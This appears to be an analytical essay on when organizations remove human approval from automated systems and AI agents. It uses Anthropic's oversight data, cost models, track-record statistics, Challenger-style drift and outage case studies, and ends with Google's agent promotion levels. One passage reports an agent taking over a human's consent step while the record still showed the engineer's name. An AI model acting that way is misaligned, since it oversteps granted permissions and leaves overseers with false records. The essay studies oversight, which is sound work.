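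According to Anthropic, users made 32 percent of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions came from users who had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done. A user who is good at steering an agent towards a useful program can still miss a command that deletes a database.

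Experience may not have caused either change. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more inclined towards automatic approval from the start. Anthropic also notes that the default setting required manual approval, so some of the rise may come from people gradually finding the setting they wanted.

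Human involvement was also less common on complex tasks. In a separate sample of actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Monitoring works well when mistakes develop slowly or someone can reverse them, which is true of much programming work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions in that sample were irreversible. For those, an interruption may come too late, whereas a working approval step would have come before the action. Monitoring also requires the sustained attention that Bainbridge thought people couldn't provide. By January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of Claude Code turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and some users told Grunde-McLaughlin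 and colleagues that they wanted to do other work while an agent ran and review the results later.

Like acceptance rates, interruption rates don't measure how many bad actions users miss. Anthropic could test the two readings by planting simulated dangerous actions in sessions that run without approval and counting how many of those actions users stop in time.

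## When does removing approval pay, and what track record justifies it?

Approval costs an organization its reviewers' time and whatever harm the delay causes. In return, it prevents some losses. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing the expected costs of their misses and false alarms. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for an approval step, which is worth keeping while

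c × e × L > r + d

where *c* is the catch rate, *e* is the share of proposals that are bad, *L* is the loss from one bad action, *r* is the cost of the reviewer's time and *d* is the cost of the delay.

Suppose an agent proposes moving traffic off faulty links. One proposal in 100 is bad, a bad one costs $20,000, and reviewers catch half of them. Approval prevents an average loss of $100 per proposal (50% × 1% × $20,000). Each review takes five minutes and costs $5 in labour, and the fault does $30 of damage for every minute it continues, so approval costs $155. Removing approval would therefore save $55 per proposal. If a bad action cost $1 million, approval would prevent an average loss of $5,000 per proposal and would be worth keeping.

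Nearly all of the $155 comes from the delay. If the fault did no damage during the delay, approval would cost $5 and still prevent $100 of losses. An organization therefore needs to know what a minute of waiting costs before it concludes that human approval is too slow.

The rule leaves out some costs, such as those of rejecting good proposals. If reviewers reject 2 percent of good proposals and each rejection costs $500, approval costs about $10 more per proposal. Companies may also count only the losses they pay for themselves. If an outage costs the company $20,000 and its customers $1 million, the company may find it worthwhile to remove approval, even though keeping it would be better once customers' losses are included.

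### When reviewers stop catching mistakes

The table compares three kinds of action, using illustrative figures and an error rate of 1 percent for each.

| Action | Loss if it is wrong | Cost of approval | Loss prevented at a 50% catch rate | Loss prevented at a 5% catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restart one web server | $500 | $5 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| Move traffic off a faulty link | $20,000 | $155 | $100 | $10 |
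| Change routing across the network | $1 million | $155 | $5,000 | $500 |

For the faulty link, the lower catch rate strengthens the case for removing approval. For the routing change, approval still saves more than it costs, even though it now stops only one bad change in 20. Removing it would make things worse, while restoring the catch rate to 50 percent would be worth $4,500 per proposal. Eric Brandwine of Amazon's security team has argued that human approval fails because people become inattentive, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* (2026). Even if he is right, that wouldn't necessarily justify removing approval from an organization's most dangerous actions.

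Approval is less valuable when an agent is more reliable, because the agent makes fewer bad proposals and reviewers probably catch a smaller share of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon suggesting that it also costs more to motivate people to look for errors as errors become rarer.

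Suppose the error rate for routing changes falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the catch rate falls from 50 percent to 5 percent. Approval now prevents $50 of losses per proposal and costs $155, so under the rule it should be removed. But the expected loss per routing change is still $1,000. Because the rule only compares approval with no approval, removing approval can be the correct result even when the agent should not be running at all.

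Harm can also grow while the agent improves. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

### Why routine actions lose approval first

Restarting a server is the first action in the table to stop needing approval because a mistake does so little harm. Reviewers' limited time is another reason to start with such actions. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a reviewer with time for a fixed number of cases should take those with the largest expected saving, so each additional review is worth less than the one before. An organization that needs to cut reviews should start with the least valuable, which are mostly routine.

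This also means that no single confidence threshold suits every action. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for when a person should check data that software has read from a document. The confidence at which checking stops being worthwhile depends on the size of the loss, the cost of review and how many errors remain after review.

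Reviewing routine actions may do harm if it tires the people who have to catch dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20 percent. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, asking for approval every time let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Asking only about the riskiest 64 percent of actions let 42 percent through. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only that more approval can be less safe. But in Yan's experiment with people, the group that saw fewer prompts blocked less overreach.

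Organizations can also protect reviewers' attention without removing approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's load and, when requests exceed the cap, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. These measures all cost money, so operational pressure discourages their use.

Removing approval may become more expensive as an organization goes on. In the model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), errors spread through actions that nobody reviewed, so the expected cost per action is

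T(a) = r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where *a* is the share of actions without review, *r* is the cost of one review, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If *h* is about a third of *r*, the cheapest policy in its worked example is to review about a fifth of actions. If *h* is 80 percent of *r*, it is to review almost all of them. Without the spreading, the cheapest policy in both cases would be to review nothing. The model assumes that reviewers catch every error, so it makes review look more valuable than it is, but it gives a good reason not to assume that removing the last approvals will be as cheap as removing the first.

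### What a clean record proves

All of these calculations need an error rate, which an organization usually has to estimate from the agent's record. That record is often a run of proposals with no known mistakes.

If an agent's error rate is *e* and its mistakes are independent, it has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of making *n* good proposals in a row. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *e* gives the highest error rate that the record can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

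e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n version to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

After 1,000 clean proposals, the error rate could still be 0.3 percent. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would get 30 of them wrong. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that requiring ten clean approvals, a rule they describe as common, still allows an error rate as high as 25.9 percent. They work for a company that makes software for controlling agents, but anyone can check the arithmetic. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robotics, puts the upper limit at 5.8 percent after 50 clean trials.

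An organization should estimate its costs from the error rate it expects, and use the 95 percent limit to see which rates it hasn't yet ruled out. If every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 1,000 clean proposals would be about 0.1 percent, or ten bad changes a day. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the limit in later calculations to be conservative can backfire.

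The limit also roughly determines how long a track record must be. With a 50 percent catch rate, approval of the faulty-link changes is no longer worthwhile once the error rate is below 1.55 percent, and about 190 clean proposals are enough to establish that. For the routing changes, the error rate must be below 0.031 percent, which takes about 9,700 clean proposals to establish. An agent that proposes 200 link changes a day could build its record in a day, while one that proposes two routing changes a week would need 93 years. Another reason routine actions lose the approval step first is that they occur often enough to produce the evidence needed.

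Taneja and Weber's proposed policy always requires approval for deployments, changes to access permissions and destructive commands, because a clean track record doesn't make an unrecoverable action recoverable.

### How a record can mislead

A record can look clean because the reviewers were careless. If they rejected none of 1,000 proposals, the record shows only that they rarely find mistakes. If they catch just 5 percent of mistakes, the agent's true error rate could be 6 percent. Careful reviewers can also hide an agent's errors if the record counts only damage from approved actions. When they stop 90 percent of bad proposals, 1,000 proposals without damage are compatible with an error rate of about 3 percent. An organization therefore has to count both the bad proposals that reviewers stopped and the damage from those they approved, including damage that appears weeks later.

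Taneja and Weber's own rule has a related weakness, which is that it gives a bad agent unlimited attempts to qualify. The rule removes approval after a long enough clean run and resets the count to zero after every rejection. An organization that can tolerate a 2 percent error rate would require 149 clean approvals in a row. By their formula, an agent that errs exactly 2 percent of the time reaches that run after an average of 965 approvals. A fixed-length trial that counts every failure avoids this problem.

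The 3/n rule also assumes the proposals are independent. A thousand restarts of identical servers in one quiet week may be closer to a few trials than to a thousand. Different situations also need separate records. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a planned test of AI agents that operate networks, calls for a few hundred clean runs in each condition to show that the chance of damage is below 1 percent. An organization would need several thousand to show the same for each of 20 kinds of fault.

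Most agents make some mistakes, which engineers try to fix. The organization then wants to know how likely the next failure is to be of a kind nobody has seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for estimating an upper limit on that probability and testing until the limit is low enough. In its simplest form, the method assumes that test cases come independently from one unchanging mix of situations, but removing approval can change that mix.

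### What proposals can't test

Slow review can hide timing faults. Suppose a link loses packets for 20 seconds while a neighbouring switch restarts. By the time an engineer opens the agent's proposal to disable the link, it has recovered, and the engineer dismisses the proposal as out of date. Without approval, the agent would disable a healthy link. Two agents could also see the same spare capacity and use it at the same moment, which is unlikely while both wait for an engineer. *Physical AI* points out that, for robots, changing how often a controller acts changes the system under test.

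A proposal also has no effect until somebody accepts it, so a record of proposals can't show how the agent responds to its own actions. An agent might move traffic off one link, overload the next, interpret the resulting losses as another fault, and disable that link too. Each proposal might look reasonable given the measurements at the time. An engineer reviewing these changes might notice the pattern before approving the third, and the record would then contain two sensible proposals and no outage.

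Large, rare losses can be missing from the record by chance. If one action in 10,000 causes a $10 million outage, the average loss is $1,000 per action, but a record of 1,000 proposals has about a 90 percent chance of including no such action.

An agent's track record may also be weak evidence of how it will perform once it has a new underlying model, new tools or a different network to manage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testers can't list every possible sequence of actions in advance, because developers build agents to be flexible. Software with a short list of actions, such as a program that restarts ports, is easier to test because it has fewer possible sequences.

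The best way to find timing and feedback faults is to let the software act on a small part of the system, as AT&T did when it tried its load-balancing software in two states. But a small trial won't reveal most rare losses or problems that appear only at full scale.

### How organizations drift

Under the cost rule, an organization estimates its losses and then decides, but two influential accounts of industrial accidents describe organizations that gave up safety margins without deciding to.

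Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as bounded by three limits, beyond which the organization goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and workers look for ways to reduce their effort. Both pressures move work towards the safety boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and over time they tend to keep those that save money or effort.

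Extra safeguards don't necessarily stop this. In a system with several layers of protection, breaching one usually has no visible effect, so people may not notice that they have lost it. Rasmussen's example was the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where separate decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and schedule made the capsizing possible, and nobody making one of them could easily see how they combined. Similarly, an engineer who stops reading an agent's proposals may not notice the lost protection if automated tests happen to catch the next few mistakes.

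Rasmussen recommended showing people where the safety boundary is and letting them practise working near it. He expected wider margins alone to erode under pressure, and safety campaigns to work only while they continued.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people inside an organization can come to see the erosion as normal. She studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" who broke the rules, but she found from the records that NASA had consistently followed its decision procedures.

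Engineers had known for years before the *Challenger* accident that hot gas was eroding the O-rings. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes warnings that looked much less clear at the time than they did afterward. A flight with damage might be followed by one with less, which suggested that a repair had worked. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again, and others happened so often that they seemed normal. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the problem was acceptable. Budget and schedule pressure discouraged a thorough investigation, and senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. NASA later accepted damage from falling foam in much the same way, until foam damage destroyed the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003.

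The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger*'s last flight. By the formula above, that record couldn't rule out a failure rate of nearly 12 percent. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100.

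In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman also objected to treating those flights as successes. The designers hadn't expected any erosion, so each eroded O-ring was evidence that they didn't understand the system. An organization that judges an agent only by the outages it causes makes the same mistake, because it ignores bad changes that happened to land on idle servers.

NASA had also loosened its standards for the turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule allowed a part to run for only half as long as two samples had run without failure. After inspectors found cracked blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the safety margin. Officials then argued that only a complete break counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

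### Pressure or evidence?

A more optimistic explanation is that automated systems gain authority because they have shown that they are reliable. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) proposes that the evidence about an agent's work on one class of task should set the maximum authority it has over that class. This is sensible advice. If it also describes what organizations do, they will measure the error rate, compare it with a standard they set beforehand, and only then stop requiring approval. If pressure is the better explanation, they will stop requiring approval when there is a backlog, a deadline or a chance to save money, even without that evidence.

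In most of the well-documented cases, pressure explains the timing of removing approval better than track record does. Facebook's repair scripts acted from the start because engineers had too much work, and the company estimated the labour saved only later. Google let software configure new clusters because management had set a deadline, and its database team automated failovers to meet a 30-second limit. Even in the cooling plants, where the advice had a good record, the operators asked for a change because following the advice took too much effort.

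Evidence, as well as pressure, influenced how far some organizations went. AT&T expanded its software nationwide after a regional trial, and Google restricted its cooling controller to a narrow range of conditions until the technology matured. Pressure alone can't explain why organizations remove approval, because radio engineers are also short of time and many still tune mobile networks by hand.

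The cost rule explains some of the differences between these cases. Suppose that wrongly removing a web server cost Facebook $20 and a review cost $5. Even if one repair in five was wrong and reviewers caught half of those, approval would have prevented only $2 of losses per repair, less than the cost of the review. Facebook could therefore reasonably let its scripts act with almost no track record. Doing the same with Google's cluster software was much less reasonable, because that software could leave a system in an inconsistent state.

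Pressure seems to determine when an organization considers removing approval, but the amount of evidence it needs should depend on how much it could lose. Drift begins when pressure also leads the organization to accept weaker evidence, as happened with the turbine blades. People inside may not notice, because each new step follows a run of successes whether they are learning or drifting. If they wrote down the required number of trials and what counts as a failure before a trial began, any later change would at least be visible.

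*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies already treat deployments without a catastrophe as evidence of safety. It uses the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as illustrations, but acknowledges that such cases show how organizations drift from their safety rules, not how often that drift ends in failure. Investigators rarely study organizations that relaxed a rule and had no accident, and some of those may have been right to relax it.

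An agent can also gain authority without pressure or evidence prompting anyone to expand it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how permissions that users grant for one purpose gradually extend to others. In one example, a process required a second person's consent, and an agent took over from the engineer who gave it. The process still recorded the consent under the engineer's name.

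## What happens to an automated system's authority after it causes an outage?

An outage can show an organization that it gave software too much authority. ETSI's procedure for mobile networks allows staff to respond by returning to manual operation. In the best-documented outages, companies switched the software off, usually during the outage. But most intended to switch it back on once they had fixed the fault or limited what the software could do, and they rarely went back to requiring approval for each change.

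### How AWS lost a database's address

The most detailed recent case is an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, customers in its Northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a service's name into the numerical addresses of machines. For DynamoDB, these machines are load balancers, which spread requests among servers. Each region has hundreds of DynamoDB load balancers, and their capacity changes too often for people to keep the DNS records up to date.

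AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) describes the two programs that do this work. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan that gives each a share of the traffic. The DNS Enactor applies the plan. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres so one can keep working if the others fail. Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

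Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later explained the failure in a talk, which Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published as an automatic transcript. With Howard's made-up plan numbers, and calling two of the Enactors A and B, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and confirms that it is newer than the plan in force.
2. Only one Enactor at a time may update a given name. A repeatedly loses its turn, waits a while after each attempt, and falls further behind.
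3. The Planner keeps writing plans. Enactor B applies plan 145 to all of DynamoDB's names in the region, then starts a clean-up that deletes very old plans.
4. A finally gets its turn and applies plan 110 to DynamoDB's main name, overwriting plan 145. It doesn't repeat the check from step 1, which is now out of date.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old, even though it is now in force. The main name no longer has any addresses.

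Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first. The designers had expected an Enactor to occasionally apply a slightly old plan, which would do little harm because a newer plan would soon replace it. They hadn't expected an Enactor to apply a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete.

The next plan should soon have repaired the damage, but a safety feature prevented this. With each update, the software saved a pointer to the previously active plan so an engineer could undo the change. The software couldn't handle a pointer to a plan that no longer existed, so every later update failed.

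Engineers therefore had to repair the records by hand. The outage began at 11:48 PM, they traced it to DNS by 12:38 AM, and they restored the records at 2:25 AM. Many of their repair tools relied on the Enactors, so they first had to get some internal tools working again. One alarm had pointed directly at the cause, but hundreds of others were also going off. The software also labelled its records with long random identifiers that are hard for a tired engineer to read.

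The effects lasted much longer than the fault. The system that starts new virtual servers depends on DynamoDB and had built up a backlog it couldn't clear without help. New servers didn't start normally again until 1:50 PM.

### Two suspensions at AWS

By 5:38 AM, about three hours after it had repaired the records, AWS had disabled the Planner and the Enactors in every region. Its engineers knew the same race condition could happen in any region, although they didn't yet know the exact sequence of events.

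They could do this because the existing records stayed in place when the software stopped. The team normally adds capacity weeks or months before it needs it, so it could manage without automatic updates for a while. Howard recommended designing systems so that staff can "freeze" them in this way. The freeze carried some risk, since AWS also uses DNS updates to move traffic away from a data centre that is partly failing, and engineers would presumably have had to do that by hand.

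AWS had fixed the race condition and validated the fix by 22 October. It deployed the fix to one region by 24 October and to all regions by 28 October. The automation was then fully back in operation, after about eight days without its authority.

To decide whether the software was safe again, the AWS team built a formal model, a mathematical description of the states the system can reach, and used software to search those states for violations of the system's invariants. A clean track record wouldn't have been enough, because Howard said that a test of this code might run a million times without producing the sequence that caused the outage.

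The model showed that the original design was correct but the running code had drifted from it. The engineers used Amazon Q, an AI assistant, to compare the code with the model. Some of the differences it found were only simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. The team corrected the code and ran the comparison again. That is strong evidence about this race, and Howard didn't present it as evidence about other faults.

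AWS restored the automation before it had finished limiting the scope of failures, so a single DNS update could still affect a whole region. In the long term, the team wants to split DynamoDB into isolated cells, each with its own DNS management, but that requires customers to update their software. Howard also discussed sending routine changes through a slower, more careful process than emergency ones. Most DNS plans came from routine changes, and with fewer of them, the race condition would never have surfaced. But an emergency process that engineers rarely use may not work when they need it, and the team hadn't decided whether to separate the two.

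During the same outage, AWS suspended another closed loop for only four and a half hours. Its Network Load Balancer checks the health of servers and removes those that fail. New servers were going into service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed its checks. This overloaded the checking system, and the software began removing capacity in entire groups of data centres.

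Engineers disabled this automatic failover at 9:36 AM, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 PM, shortly after the problem with new servers ended. In a summary published three days after the outage, AWS said it was still working on a new limit on how much capacity one load balancer may remove in such a failover.

So this software got its old authority back before the new limit was ready. That may have been sensible, since the conditions that led to its error had ended, and without failover a real fault could have cut off customers. But if those conditions had returned that week, the software could have made the same error again.

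### How other companies responded

Google's *Emergency Response* and *Postmortem Culture* describe an undated incident in which software erased the disks of thousands of servers. Google Cloud (2019) reported that maintenance software had shut down part of the system controlling its network. GitHub (2012), which hosts programmers' code, explained two outages that its database software had made worse. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for other companies' websites, described a clean-up task that cut off some of its customers. The table compares these cases with the two at AWS.

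| Case | What the software could do without approval | What went wrong with its checks | What staff switched off | What came back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, disk erasure | Wipe servers that Google was retiring | It read an empty list as "every server" | The team's automation, then other automation and maintenance | The same process with more checks |
| GitHub, 2012 | Move the main database to a standby server | It mistook an overloaded database for a failed one | Automatic failover of that database | Failover started by staff, then automatic failover again by 2016 |
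| Google Cloud, 2019 | Stop programs on machines due for maintenance | It could stop programs in several locations at once | The maintenance software | Google promised to restore it only with a block on such requests |
| AWS DNS, 2025 | Change the addresses of a regional service | It checked only once that its plan was current | The Planner and Enactors worldwide | Both, within about eight days, with the race fixed |
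| AWS load balancer, 2025 | Take equipment out of service | It judged healthy equipment to be faulty | Automatic failover | The same failover after four and a half hours, with a cap to follow |
| Cloudflare, 2026 | Withdraw customers' internet addresses | A faulty query selected every entry, not only those due for deletion | The clean-up task | Safer tools for changing configurations across the network |

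In Google's disk-erasure case, the software was retiring a small group of servers that kept copies of content close to users. The request ran twice. The first run had already processed the servers, so the second run got an empty list of active servers in that group. Another program treated the empty list as no filter and sent all such servers worldwide for erasure.

Cloudflare's clean-up task failed in much the same way. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) explains that the server should have returned only the entries marked for deletion, but it returned every entry. A cap on how many machines or addresses one run could affect would have limited the damage in both cases, even if nobody foresaw the bug. Google blamed insufficient rate limits as well as the faulty query.

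Google's users noticed little beyond slightly slower responses, because larger data centres took over the traffic. Engineers reinstalled the servers using a streamlined manual process, which took two days by one of Google's accounts and three by another. They then spent several weeks auditing the automation and adding checks.

Three years later, Google had a similar incident in which a number of these server groups went out of service. Google credits the earlier changes with making the second incident much smaller, though they didn't prevent another mistake. A single comparison can't show how much each change helped, but the recurrence confirms that Google had kept the process largely automatic.

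The 2019 Google Cloud outage shows how hard it can be to withdraw authority quickly. The maintenance software began shutting down the network's control programs at 11:45 AM, and engineers didn't halt it until 1:01 PM. The network could run for several minutes without them, but then it lost much of its capacity. The engineers' diagnostic tools had to compete for what was left, and some staff had to travel to secure facilities built for such emergencies.

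Google planned to fix the maintenance software and to make the cluster manager, which carries out that software's requests, reject any request to stop programs in several places at once, "regardless of origin". The limit in the cluster manager is more useful than a fix to the maintenance software alone, because it also applies to other software and to engineers. Google's report, published four days after the outage, gives no date for switching the maintenance software back on.

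Cloudflare took 50 minutes to stop its clean-up task, according to the timeline in ilert's *Postmortem Library*. By then the task had withdrawn many of the addresses that customers bring to Cloudflare's network, so other networks no longer had a route to them. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the task affected 25 percent of these address blocks and that the outage lasted just over six hours.

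The task was part of a safety programme, Code Orange: Fail Small, which aimed to replace risky manual steps with safe automated ones. Employees had been removing customers' addresses by hand, which Cloudflare considered risky. The new automation caused another outage, but Cloudflare continued to automate and later announced that it had completed its resilience work, including new tools for safer configuration changes. An outage can therefore lead a company to automate more.

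### Why approval seldom returns

Requiring human approval would probably not have prevented the AWS outage. Plan 110 was good when the Planner wrote it, and it was the newer plan when Enactor A checked it. A reviewer would have seen nothing wrong with applying it, or with deleting very old plans, which was routine. Checking the plan's age again at the moment of the update would have been more useful.

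A human reviewer might have helped more in the cases where software selected far too much. Someone who expected to retire one group of servers would probably object to a request to erase all of them, if the request stated the number. But an automatic cap can block the same request without waiting for a person. Once an outage has shown a company which limit was missing, the company can therefore add that limit and turn the software back on without requiring human approval.

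Companies also have practical reasons to restore the software. Google acknowledges that automation has been "actively harmful on a number of occasions", but says that many of its systems can no longer do without it. Every day, thousands of its machines enter service, fail or go in for repair without its reliability engineers doing any work. Google also warns that manual operation can become impossible because the functions that allowed it no longer exist. AWS came close to this problem when it found that many of its repair tools depended on the broken Enactors.

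Still, AWS managed for days without the software that normally maintains DynamoDB's records. It could because it only had to leave those records alone. Doing all of the software's work by hand would have been much harder. An organization that can safely freeze a system has time to investigate before it restores any authority. If it can't, it may have to choose between running faulty software and shutting down the service.

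### GitHub's four-year reversal

Cases of an automated system permanently losing authority are hard to find in companies' own accounts. The closest example is GitHub, which put people back in charge of an action that software had been taking by itself.

In September 2012, GitHub's engineers were changing the structure of its main database, which slowed it down. The failover software took failed health checks to mean that the database had died, and moved the work to a standby server. According to Joosery's *Failover for MySQL Replication (and others)*, the standby hadn't yet loaded frequently used data into memory, so it too became overloaded and failed its checks. The software then tried to move the work back. zillablog's *Shoot the Automated Failure in the Head* adds that staff then put the software into "maintenance mode" to prevent further failovers.

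GitHub concluded that any member of its operations team would have answered "a resounding no" if asked whether to fail over. It changed the configuration so that only the operations team could start a failover of this database, but said that automatic failover was an excellent strategy in many other situations.

GitHub's claim is plausible, although it was made with hindsight and reviewers in experiments often approve bad proposals. The staff knew they were in the middle of a demanding change to the database, and the software lacked that information. Failovers of a main database are also rare enough that staff wouldn't overlook a request for one among hundreds of routine prompts. Approval is more useful under these conditions than it would have been for AWS's DNS plans.

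The payment processor Braintree gave software more control after an outage, the opposite of what GitHub did. An operating system bug had taken down a main database at Braintree for about eight minutes. Braintree's *How I learned to stop worrying and love automated failover* puts the payments the company normally processes in that time at more than $75,000. Braintree then automated its database failover with Pacemaker, the same program that GitHub had reconfigured to wait for its staff. Both decisions could have been right, because GitHub's software had acted when it should have waited, while Braintree wanted to recover faster than it had.

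GitHub's reversal wasn't permanent either. In December 2016, GitHub (2016) described automated failovers again, now using a tool called Orchestrator, so people had made the failover decision themselves for at most a little over four years. That is far longer than AWS's eight days, perhaps because GitHub had no single bug to fix. Its software had followed its rules, but failed health checks were a poor reason to move that database.

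### What companies don't publish

We can't tell from these cases how often software loses authority after an outage, because companies choose which outages to describe. AWS publishes a summary only when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers, and it lists 18 such summaries from 2011 to 2025. Cloudflare also reports smaller problems, such as a 25-minute incident in which an automated configuration error sent other networks' traffic through Miami (Herdes and Strickx, 2026, *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*). Differences between the two companies' lists therefore partly reflect what each decides to publish.

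The successes are even harder to count. AWS hasn't said how many DNS plans its Enactors applied correctly before October 2025. If they had applied hourly plans in 30 regions for three years with one outage, the failure rate would have been about one in 790,000. Without the real figure, nobody outside AWS can compare the software's error rate with that of engineers doing the same work by hand.

Most public records also omit near misses. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a script at Google that marked every load balancer of one kind as retired. These machines carried all the traffic entering the data centres, and they kept working only because the change had not reached them. Perot and Schulman also presented a service that checks automated actions against safety limits. They said it had "prevented many outages" but gave no number.

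In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely asked whether the race condition behind the outage had happened before and, if so, what AWS had done about it. An earlier race that did no damage would have been a warning, like the eroded O-rings on the space shuttle.

Some companies disclose little even about very large failures. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) attributes Facebook's six-hour outage in October 2021 to commands issued during routine maintenance. Communications of the ACM reports that a bug in an audit tool played a part. Facebook's DNS servers then lost contact with its data centres and withdrew their own routes, which made them unreachable although they were still running. When the magazine asked about the audit tool, a spokesman said Facebook had nothing to add to its blog post.

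Published accounts tend to describe the withdrawal of authority more fully than its return. A company writes its report soon after an outage, when it can say that it has switched the software off but not when it will switch it back on. InfoQ (2025) was still reporting in November that AWS hadn't addressed the race condition, although by Howard's account the fix had reached every region by 28 October. Someone who read only the first reports could mistake an eight-day suspension for a lasting change. But a small company that permanently returned a task to its engineers after a minor failure would have little reason to tell anyone.

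## How far have AI agents moved from proposing changes to making them?

Google has an AI agent, AI Operator, that changes live systems without an engineer's approval, but only for minor incidents. It is the first to respond when a Google service raises an alert. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it investigates several possible causes at once, using examples of how engineers handled similar incidents, and then selects a mitigation. If the operation is critical, an engineer must accept the mitigation before it takes effect.

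It then waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. When it can't find the cause, or the situation is outside the limits Google has set, it calls an engineer and passes on its notes.

Google doesn't define a minor incident, but it wants agents to take over routine, predictable problems, such as local capacity shortages and known temporary failures.

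### How an agent gets promoted at Google

Google starts its agents at L2, where they prepare a change but need approval to carry it out. An agent can move to L3 for a well-defined kind of incident after it shows "sustained, statistically significant success rates" on past incidents where people have verified the right response. Google tests agents nightly on recent incidents. A mitigation counts as correct only if it matches the verified response exactly, so an agent that recommends undoing a release must name the right program and version.

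This is a better test than an approval log because Google compares the agent with a known answer, so a careless approver can't make the agent look good. But the known answers also depend on people paying attention. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, Google's software suggests a description of what the engineer did, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects it. An engineer tired from a long outage may accept a wrong description, and Google would then test the agent against it.

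The tests also don't account for how much harm a wrong answer would do. Wrongly restarting one server and wrongly moving a whole region's traffic each count as one mistake. And because the incidents are already over, the tests can't show how an agent would respond to the effects of its own actions.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the success rate an agent needs, the number of incidents or the length of the trial. Statistical significance doesn't show that an agent is reliable enough, since its success rate can be significantly above 80 percent and still far too low. By the 3/n rule, an agent would need about 300 correct answers in a row to rule out an error rate above 1 percent.

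They give two reasons for an agent to be at L2, the approval stage. Either a safety check has failed, or the stage is "short-lived as a means to build trust in humans" that the safety nets are adequate. They add that an agent must show high precision to overcome "human hesitancy" before it reaches L3. The approval stage therefore exists partly to reassure engineers, but their confidence would be a poor guide to when it should end, because they can stop hesitating out of habit after approving many changes. The nightly tests protect against ending it too early only if Google sets a standard and holds its agents to it.

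### Why Google wants agents to act

AI tools help developers write code much faster, and Google is planning for development to become four times as fast. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that operations teams must let agents act on live systems to support that growth without raising the cost of operations. If each software change causes as many incidents as before, quadrupling the number of changes would give the same engineers four times as many incidents to handle.

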